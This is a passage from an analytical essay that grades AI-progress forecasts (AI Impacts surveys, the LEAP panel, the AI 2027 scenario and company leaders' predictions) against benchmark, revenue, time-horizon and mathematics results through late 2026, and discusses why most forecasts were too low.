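The 2023 survey does cover those years. Besides the payment site and the fine-tuned language model, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also report at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could create a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new one.

Nobody formally rules on these milestones, so judging whether models have met them takes some inference. Models can probably build a payment site, which is a smaller job than Claude's C compiler or the projects in Greenblatt's trials. The main doubt is quality, because Greenblatt found the code poor and a site that leaks card numbers would hardly count. They seem more likely to have met the milestone for fine-tuning a language model, because that is routine work compared with the RE-Bench problems, on which the best model had surpassed the experts' reference solutions by the end of 2025.

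Both tasks therefore seem to have become feasible in about half the time the researchers expected. The true time may be shorter, because nobody looked for the first model that could do them. Judging the song is harder. It would take a blind listening test, and the result would depend on the listeners and the musician chosen for comparison. All three tasks had early forecast dates, so they can't show whether the survey's later milestones will also arrive sooner than forecast.

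AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, under a title describing advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". By then, one forecast, about mathematics, had already proved badly wrong.

### LEAP's benchmark forecasts

The LEAP panel's members gave their first answers in the summer of 2025, so there has been less time to test their forecasts, but several can already be compared with outcomes. The table includes a revenue forecast that Todd reports.

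| Question | Median forecast | Result so far | Same measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 | No, Epoch AI corrected many of the problems |
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems, 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% | Roughly, but the problems change each quarter |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Yes |
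| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 | Yes, until METR changed its tasks in November |

Panelists forecast the highest FrontierMath score that any model would reach by January 1 of 2026, 2028 and 2031. The institute gave them o4-mini's April 2025 score of 19% as a baseline. The median expert forecast 75% by the start of 2031. According to Todd, a model had reached 94% by September 2026, passing that forecast more than four years early.

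However, the forecast and the result come from different versions of the test. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. In the three tiers that the LEAP question covers, it corrected 123 of the original 300 problems and removed five more, changing 43% in total. Digital Applied (2026), a technology blog, reports that every model's score rose while the ranking stayed about the same, as we would expect if errors in the answer key had caused correct work to be marked wrong.

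It is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the corrections, because the later scores also come from newer models. On the original problems, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those whose solutions OpenAI had seen and 42% of those it had not, or about 50% of all the problems, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The gap between the two groups could be due to chance. Shortly after the correction, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro each scored about 87% on the new version, which is easier in that right answers once marked wrong now count.

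The institute had planned for such a change. Under the rules that Murphy and colleagues print, if Epoch AI altered the problems, the institute would pay Epoch AI or a contractor to run the leading models on the April 2025 version. If that proved impossible, it would consult at least three outside experts. Using the original version could make the experts' forecast of 75% impossible to reach. If right answers were marked wrong on every faulty problem, a perfect mathematician would score only 57%. For a perfect model to reach 75%, right answers would have to be accepted on at least two in five of the faulty problems.

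Many of the errors may have been minor, so the real ceiling is probably higher than 57%. But the corrected test seems a fairer way to judge the panel's foresight. An expert who forecast 75% presumably imagined a model that could solve three quarters of some very hard problems. Models could do that within about a year of the survey instead of five and a half years.

Todd has also been on the panel since August 2025 and gives a personal forecast of 32% for the end of 2026, but LEAP's question did not include that date. If the 32% was for the start of 2026, it should be compared with the 40.7% that Epoch AI recorded for the end of 2025. Todd's forecast would then have been about nine points too low, instead of more than 60.

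The LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts failed even sooner. In a survey open from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the 2030 forecast. The problems change every quarter and later sets may be harder, but the institute says the question can no longer settle below 33%, so the 2026 forecast is certain to be too low.

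Todd gives a higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025, without explaining how it relates to the institute's 33%. The gap may mean less than it seems to because the test was so small. A reader's comment on the institute's article points out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% is five problems and 53% would be eight. A model that solves five out of 15 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

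The commenter uses the same point to argue that GPT-5.2's advance was modest. At the time of the survey, the top four models had each solved one problem, and all models together had solved three. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. That is a good reason not to read the jump from 7% to 33% as a fivefold gain in ability. But the commenter slightly understates the advance, because GPT-5.2 alone solved what had previously taken several models.

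Panelists disagreed about whether progress would be slow. A quarter of the superforecasters expected AI models to score at least 60% on the hard problems by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's forecast. Some of these higher forecasts may prove right, or even too low.

### Revenue and use at work

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had already reached $100 billion by July. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had also underestimated revenue a year earlier. Todd's own median forecast for frontier AI companies was $225 billion, which Todd now suspects was too high, though it may not be. The three companies in the AI Digest question had $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, and if revenue kept growing as fast as it did between then and July, it would reach about $230 billion by the end of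 2026.

Panelists also underestimated how much people would use AI at work, but the comparison is misleading because they had been given an outdated starting figure. According to Todd, most expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. Those who answered 4% were forecasting that use would double from the 2% they had been given. Use rose by only about 40% from the revised starting figure of 4.1%, so these panelists overestimated growth even though the level they forecast was too low.

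### The time horizon

When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its spring 2026 survey, the best model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours. All three groups expected the horizon to roughly double by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Judging by their forecast, the experts were relying on the older, slower trend. Growth from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of December is a doubling about every seven months. At METR's newer rate of one doubling every 131 days, the horizon would have reached 5.8 hours by the end of the year, close to the six hours that Todd predicted. A panelist who extended METR's newer trend would have been much less surprised by Mythos.

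The experts' median date of 2030 for an eight-hour horizon was even more cautious. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only one and a quarter doublings, so progress would have to slow from a doubling every seven months in 2026 to one every two or three years afterwards. The experts seem likely to have answered the two questions separately, without checking one against the other, though some may have expected AI companies to run short of money or ideas. The superforecasters' date of 2028 fits their 2026 forecast better, and the public's date of 2037 fits its own forecast worst.

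METR's latest results, from November 2026, use longer tasks than the panelists had in mind. The time horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra is a work week, with no success rate given. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, Astra's 80% horizon would be roughly four to ten hours, because earlier models' 80% horizons were between a tenth and a quarter as long as their 50% horizons. Even four hours is above all three medians for 2026, and ten hours is past what experts expected around 2030.

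The panel's forecasts of AI's effect on society have risen slightly since 2025. In both the first wave and the spring of 2026, the institute asked how large that effect would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. On the new questions about time horizons and AGI, the superforecasters predicted slightly faster progress than the experts. In the 2022 tournament, they had been more cautious than the experts about AI, which made their forecasts much less accurate.

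### Mathematics, the largest miss

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. Twenty-five years later, mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved a second, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November, also with AI's help. In the meantime, as Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

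In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, AI researchers forecast when AI would solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem of the rank of a Millennium Prize problem. By Todd's account, their median answer was about 2054. AI did so in 21 months rather than 30 years, about 17 times as fast as forecast. This is by far the largest miss in these surveys. It is slightly larger still under AI Impacts' definition of "feasible", because a task can become feasible up to a year before anyone does it.

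LEAP's question was worded differently and had much stricter rules. Panelists gave the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. For 2030, the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. For 2040, the experts' median was 60%, but a quarter of them said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. If the experts' median rose steadily between those dates, it would reach 50% around 2037 or 2038.

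That is about 16 years earlier than the researchers' date, although the LEAP panelists were given the harder test. The panelists answered at least half a year later than the researchers, and a solution found with AI's help could count. However, the answer is no without a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute that the problem is solved. If humans found the solution with AI's help, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that AI's part was original and important, and that the solvers probably couldn't have produced the solution without it.

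Clay is slow to recognize solutions. The superforecaster Dan Mayland, a LEAP author, read its rules before answering and describes them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A solution must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. For the Poincaré conjecture, seven years passed between publication and Clay's announcement. Mayland saw that a solution would have to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, and gave that a 2% chance. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the medians, mainly because Demis Hassabis had suggested in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

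On Mayland's reading of the rules, the 2027 question will settle as no because Clay can't recognize the solution before September 2028, even though AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem more than a year before the deadline. His 2% forecast would then earn an almost perfect score. Todd gave a 7% chance for 2027 and now calls it "woefully off". That is true as a judgement of what AI could do, but the forecast will probably score very well as an answer to LEAP's question.

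The 2030 question could resolve yes or no. If a journal publishes one of the proofs by the end of 2028 and mathematicians accept it quickly, Clay could act in time. If recognition takes as long as it did for the Poincaré conjecture, it will come in about 2033, and the panel's 20% forecast will look good even though AI had produced the proof four years before the deadline.

The panelists may have underestimated AI, or they may just have read the small print, which Mayland thought might explain why their medians for 2030 were so low. The small print can't explain much of the forecast for 2040, because a solution from 2033 would still count after a seven-year wait, and the median expert still saw a 40% chance of failure. It also doesn't explain the researchers' 2054, since their question didn't involve Clay. Most of the researchers did think that such problems were decades out of AI's reach.

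In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee what happened. According to Todd, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Mayland had at least considered why people might be wrong here. Tasks that are hard for humans are often easy for computers, so he tried not to assume that a machine must also fail at a problem mathematicians had been unable to solve for a century.

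The proofs also bear on the three scenarios for 2030 from LEAP's first wave. In the slow scenario, AI systems "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems", and nearly all scientific breakthroughs still come from human-run labs. By the autumn of 2026, that description no longer fit mathematics. In software, the moderate scenario has AI handling almost all freelance jobs of up to five days. Astra's reported work week is about that long, but completing almost all such jobs as reliably as a professional is a far stricter standard than METR's. The scenarios also cover household robots, where forecasts of slow progress could still prove right, as well as novels and driverless cars. Panelists who vote in 2030 will have to weigh all of these areas together.

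### When AI would forecast as well as people

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend in AI scores on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Reports that AI had matched them came in July 2026, four months before the central date and within the interval. Good Judgment, which certifies many superforecasters, objected to those reports.

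Metaculus offers a separate check by regularly running contests between teams of bots and professional forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* combines four of these contests with other analyses and ranks the bots above the public, close to the Metaculus crowd, and behind the professionals. The professionals' lead has since almost disappeared. On questions from May to August 2026, ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which Metaculus treats as a statistical tie. The gap was about 20 points in spring 2025.

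The tie was between teams, so it doesn't mean that any single bot is as good as a top human forecaster. Pooling forecasts helps most when team members make different mistakes, so bots built on the same few models may gain less from it than ten people do. If so, a typical bot may compare better with a typical professional than the team scores suggest.

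## The AI 2027 scenario and the predictions of company leaders

Most respondents to those surveys expected moderate progress, so models could surprise them without surprising everyone. *AI 2027* and company leaders predicted that AI would transform the world within a few years, so their forecasts are a harder test for the models.

### A scenario with numbers attached

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, describes how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that few earlier scenarios had followed AI development all the way through in plausible detail. The scenario also gives numbers and dates that readers can check.

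| Forecast | Date in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5% in August 2025 |
| 65% on OSWorld | Mid-2025 | 62% in late September 2025, on a revised version |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue at $18 billion | End of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| AI makes software research for AI 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 | Disputed |

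The AI 2027 authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the main events, but one of them wrote in July 2025 that their medians ranged from about 2028 to 2033. The gap comes partly from the long tail of late dates, and may also come partly from writing a story one step at a time.

Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking three. If the writer picks the most likely time for each step, the story takes ten months. But the chance that all ten steps take one month is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, and both the median and the most likely total are 18 months. Readers raised this problem in the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025). A co-author replied that the team had also adjusted the scenario to make it plausible as a whole, which probably reduced the bias.

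### The pace ratio

A scenario describes a whole path, so we can compare how long the story and the real world took to reach the same point:

pace ratio = time taken in the scenario / time taken in reality.

If the scenario reaches a level after eight months and the real world takes twelve, the ratio is 8/12, or 0.67. When progress is steady, this equals the actual gain divided by the forecast gain.

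The two methods can differ a lot when progress is uneven. AI 2027 forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The gain was 2.5 points out of the predicted 13, a ratio of 0.19. Measured by time, the ratio was probably higher. The co-author said "mid-2025" meant the end of August, about five months after publication. By Epoch AI's count, the best score was still only 80.9% after nine months, so the time ratio must be below 5/9, or 0.56, but nobody could calculate it exactly until a model reached 85%.

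The scenario ends with superintelligence about 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 33/0.65, or about 51 months, which means mid-2029. This assumes that progress stays at 65% of the scenario's pace, which is doubtful because AI speeds up its own development in the scenario.

### How the authors graded themselves

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates that progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. SWE-bench Verified was one of the measures that lagged furthest behind the predictions, both in the scenario and in the AI Digest survey. Company valuations were also behind the scenario's schedule. The authors think, with great uncertainty, that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released before the scenario appeared.

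Revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario. This is useful evidence because a company can train a model for a test more easily than it can persuade customers to pay, and Todd prefers revenue to benchmarks for this reason in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Revenue seems to have stayed ahead. *AI 2027* forecast $55 billion for the leading company during 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July, so at least one of them had $50 billion or more.

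The speed-up of AI research got the lowest grade, at about 17% of the scenario's pace. Nobody observes this speed-up directly, so it has to be estimated. After publishing the scenario, the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore close to their original estimate for the start of the scenario. Despite the low grade, the speed-up may have grown about as fast as they expected, from a lower starting point.

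The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast we use. The 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace in the original graph, which contained an error, and 1.04 times the pace in a corrected version. In the corrected version, the horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is probably four to ten hours, if the reported work week is its 50% horizon. That would leave it three and a half to five doublings short of the forecast, although companies may have better models in-house.

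Any overall grade also depends on how the measures are combined. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within categories first and got 58% to 66%. Treating all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors graded their own work, but they chose the method that gave the lower result and had a sensible reason for it.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working figure, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. However, they had dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including SWE-bench Verified, and some predictions about computing, so part of the improvement may come from a change in what they counted. They also acknowledged that some events in the scenario had not happened as predicted. The scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's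 AI projects by mid-2026, but they saw no sign of that.

AI 2027's authors didn't expect progress to match the scenario's pace, so a grade of 65% or 75% doesn't by itself show that their forecasts were too bold. In the scenario, AI can do all the coding by March 2027, 23 months after publication. An author with a median of mid-2028 for that milestone expected it to take 39 months, which implies an average pace of about 60% of the scenario's. For a median of mid-2033, the figure is less than 25%. Progress in 2025 was therefore slower than in the scenario but probably a little faster than most of its authors expected, if they expected a steady pace.

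### Two outside checks

The first outside check, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), appeared in mid-July. It compared the two benchmark forecasts with the best published scores, 45.2% on OSWorld and 75% on SWE-bench Verified, and suggested that the forecast scores might take twice as long to reach as predicted. Stretching the scenario's whole timeline by the same factor would move self-improving AI from 2027 to 2029. The co-author mostly agreed with the direction but thought two early results were too little evidence for such a large conclusion.

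The July post also criticized a public tracker that gave the scenario a score of 100%. Many of the predictions the tracker counted were very general or had already come true by April, such as the prediction that the better AI agents are expensive.

*Checking in on AI-2027* assessed the forecasts much more favorably in early October. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had just scored 62% on OSWorld and 82% on SWE-bench Verified, and a system built on GPT-5 reached 70% on OSWorld a few days later. The post concluded that the forecasts were late "by weeks, not months".

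That verdict is too generous. Being a month late on a five-month forecast means progress ran at 5/6, or 0.83, of the predicted pace, and the same pace would add several months to the dates in 2027. The scores weren't quite comparable either. The new results came from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the original test. One older model scored eight points higher on it than on the original, and another scored seven points lower. The 82% on SWE-bench Verified came from running many attempts in parallel and picking one. A reader who compared it with an earlier score achieved the same way found growth of about two points a month, or 0.67 of the three points a month the forecast implied. That ratio is close to the forecasters' own overall grade.

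Neither check tests the scenario's most distinctive claim, that AI would take over research in 2027. People who doubted this claim mostly expected similar benchmark scores in 2025, and one sceptical commenter's expectations began to differ significantly from the scenario only at the start of 2027. Accurate forecasts for 2025 are therefore weak evidence for the scenario's claims about 2027.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

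The measure with the lowest grade in February became the most important one in November. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on November 5, after eleven weeks of access to internal data and about 15 staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main evidence that METR could publish was Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's combined index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

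Reasonable analyses give very different estimates. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

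In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's findings to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Arithmetic gives almost the same figure. If total progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds 0.72, making progress 1.72 times as fast. The table repeats the calculation for METR's other estimates and for the case where AI causes only half of the acceleration.

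| METR's analysis | Total speed-up | AI causes 80% of the extra | AI causes 50% of the extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| All companies' models | 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| Highest estimate | 2.9 | 2.52 | 1.95 |

The authors estimated that a 1.7-fold speed-up put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's figure for the end of 2026 is higher, at 1.9, but it covers only software research, while the 1.7 covers all progress, including progress from more computing power. Less than three months earlier, the authors had used their statistical model to forecast the same quantity. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the model gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November.

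The speed-up was estimated rather than measured, and the error bars are wide, so it isn't clear that AI beat even bold forecasters. If the true speed-up was 1.3, the forecast was much less wrong than it looks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. That range was about right if the analysis that includes all companies' models is the best one, but far too low if the main estimate is better.

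### Is the speed-up believable?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double the overall pace of AI progress. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up labour by a factor of *x* speeds up discovery by only √*x*, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to around ten times.

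In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold speed-up. That fits the calculation, but people seem to overstate such figures. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median gain in the value of their work was a factor of 1.4 to 2. Code output also implies a lower figure. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated that this implies a speed-up of √8, or about 2.8, if researchers used to spend half their time coding. This estimate assumes that the code is as good as before and that AI doesn't help with anything else.

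Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI makes researchers even seven times as fast. Under the same kind of model, a sevenfold speed-up implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. In OpenAI's survey of its own researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the latest AI, which Tadepalli converts into a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The survey is weaker evidence against a sevenfold speed-up than it seems, because it compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI.

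Tadepalli's other objection is stronger. METR ruled out growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. According to one model, if this computing power grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. AI might then account for only around half of the acceleration.

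Outsiders can't determine whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR relied on. Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's, though. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI wasn't yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of that report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accordingly says that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

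### Timelines that moved both ways

The AI 2027 forecasts moved later during 2025 and then sharply earlier. They mostly concern two milestones. An *automated coder* is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The second milestone, a *superhuman AI researcher*, is more demanding. A company would rather rely on this AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

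| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues were responding mainly to METR's faster trend in time horizons, and they shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three. This second change is a judgement about what a score means, and no benchmark result can confirm it directly.

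METR's report was the biggest reason for the November revision. The revision gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Its simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the full model that matched the 1.7 estimate moved the median to February 2027. The revision was published quickly, with a warning that the modelling might contain errors.

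Others changed their views less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thought many people were only now accepting what the companies had been saying for months. Tadepalli argued that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon master other fields, where data may be harder to collect.

In the November forecast, the authors return to the year in their original story, after expecting slower progress for much of the time in between. They don't deserve credit for both views, so a fair review will score each forecast separately, using the probabilities they gave at the time.

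### What company leaders predicted

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades well-known public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five and judged that only one had come true. Heads of AI companies made three of the other four.

| Prediction | Ledger's verdict | A closer reading |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Missed | Late, but roughly true at Anthropic by mid-2026 |
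| Sam Altman, January 2025: the first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | Missed | Partly right, mainly for programmers |
| Elon Musk, March 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Missed | Missed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky: AI may win Olympiad gold by 2025 | Came true | Not a company leader, and perhaps under 50% |

Amodei's deadline for AI to write 90% of code was September 2025, but he didn't say whose code he meant. AI never came close to writing 90% of all the world's code. For Anthropic's own code, figures in the company's *When AI builds itself* allow a rough estimate. If its engineers merged eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and typed no more of it themselves, AI wrote at least 88%. If Amodei meant Anthropic's code, he was at most about nine months late. But he had allowed only six months, so his pace ratio could have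 been as low as 0.4, which is worse than the overall grade for *AI 2027*.

Altman wrote only that we "may" see such agents, a prediction so cautious that it could hardly fail. He also expected them to materially change companies' output. Anthropic's coding agent was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025 and more than $2.5 billion by the following February, so some companies clearly found uses for it. Agents for everyday tasks, such as ordering food, struggled to attract users. The Ledger's verdict therefore seems harsh for software but fair for most other work.

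Musk's prediction failed. In July 2025 the best AI systems couldn't beat the best school students at the Mathematical Olympiad, let alone the best mathematicians.

Yudkowsky may have put the probability of Olympiad gold well below 50%, so counting it as a successful prediction gives him credit for saying that it was possible. Without this prediction, all of the Ledger's settled predictions would be misses.

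Todd's review of recent forecasts found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, which seems to contradict the Ledger's three misses out of three. Much of the disagreement comes from how each chooses and scores predictions. The Ledger selects the "loudest" ones, which are likely to be the boldest, and gives no credit for near misses. It counts a forecast that comes true nine months late as a miss, though that error is small for someone who wants to know roughly when AI will transform programming. Including Eric Schmidt's correct forecast about mathematics would also improve the leaders' record, though he no longer ran Google when he made it.

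Deadlines also affect the tally, because the boldest predictions come due first and can fail while more cautious ones remain open. Demis Hassabis's forecast of AGI in five to ten years can't be proven wrong until 2035. Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI" will exist by early 2027 is much riskier. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but had to work out what would count as success and calls the prediction unlikely to come true. It also says it would have been better if Anthropic had made intermediate predictions, which would have let outsiders check its progress before the deadline.

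## What the results imply for forecasting AI progress

Company leaders mostly overestimated how quickly AI would progress, while nearly everyone else underestimated it. Todd's rough estimate is that what leaders predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months. The right correction for underestimates depends on their cause. Forecasters who extended an outdated growth rate should switch to the new one, but those who were merely unlucky should change nothing.

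### Why most forecasts were too low

Todd's main explanation is that progress sped up and forecasters expected it to slow down again. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the previous year's faster pace would last, so many of Todd's own forecasts fell about halfway between the old rate and the new.

The best score on Epoch AI's combined index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration of 40%, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to October 2024. The faster pace has continued. The top score was 154 at the end of 2025, and at the old rate it would have reached 162 by the end of 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that on 23 October, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 and two other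 models scored higher.

Because an analyst who looks for a break in a trend can usually find one, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later results. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. On those three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. The exception was WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best, but there was only a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

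Several upward-bending curves also did well, so we can't tell from the data whether the new pace is steady or still rising. The forum post *General capability* argues, more fundamentally, that ability has no natural unit and that the spacing of points on Epoch AI's index depends on modelling choices, as it does for IQ. That is a good reason not to say that AI itself improved twice as fast. It matters less for explaining why the forecasts missed, because anyone who extended the old line on the same index would have forecast too low, whatever its points measure.

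The LEAP panel's time-horizon forecasts implied a doubling about every seven months, which is consistent with a return to the old rate. But such a return can't explain the misses in the 2021 contest, because the largest, on MATH, came in June 2022, nearly two years before the index sped up.

Todd also blames a mistake in arithmetic. A rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, the three rises are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20. (Doubling is a poor guide at higher scores, since going from 40% to 80% adds 1.79.) Forecasters who make this mistake will expect roughly equal gains in percentage points, which means shrinking gains in log-odds while scores are low. The medians from two projects can show whether forecasts follow this pattern.

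| Median forecast | Period | Expected gain per year, points | Expected gain per year, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2021 contest | First year | 5.8 | 0.67 |
| MATH, 2021 contest | Next three years | 13.1 | 0.67 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro hard problems, LEAP experts | First year | 7 | 0.82 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro hard problems, LEAP experts | Next four years | 4.8 | 0.28 |

The LEAP experts' answers look like Todd's mistake. If they had expected the first year's pace in log-odds to continue, they would have forecast about 81% for 2030 instead of 33%. But thinking in log-odds only helps forecasters who also get the speed about right. The contest's forecasters followed the curve almost perfectly and still missed by more, because the actual first-year gain in log-odds was nearly four times what they expected.

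The superforecasters' habit of expecting little change helps explain why they missed by the most in 2022, but it is a weaker explanation for why so many people missed. The experts' forecasts for the AI benchmarks were also too low, and the same caution made the superforecasters more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected slightly faster AI progress than the experts did.

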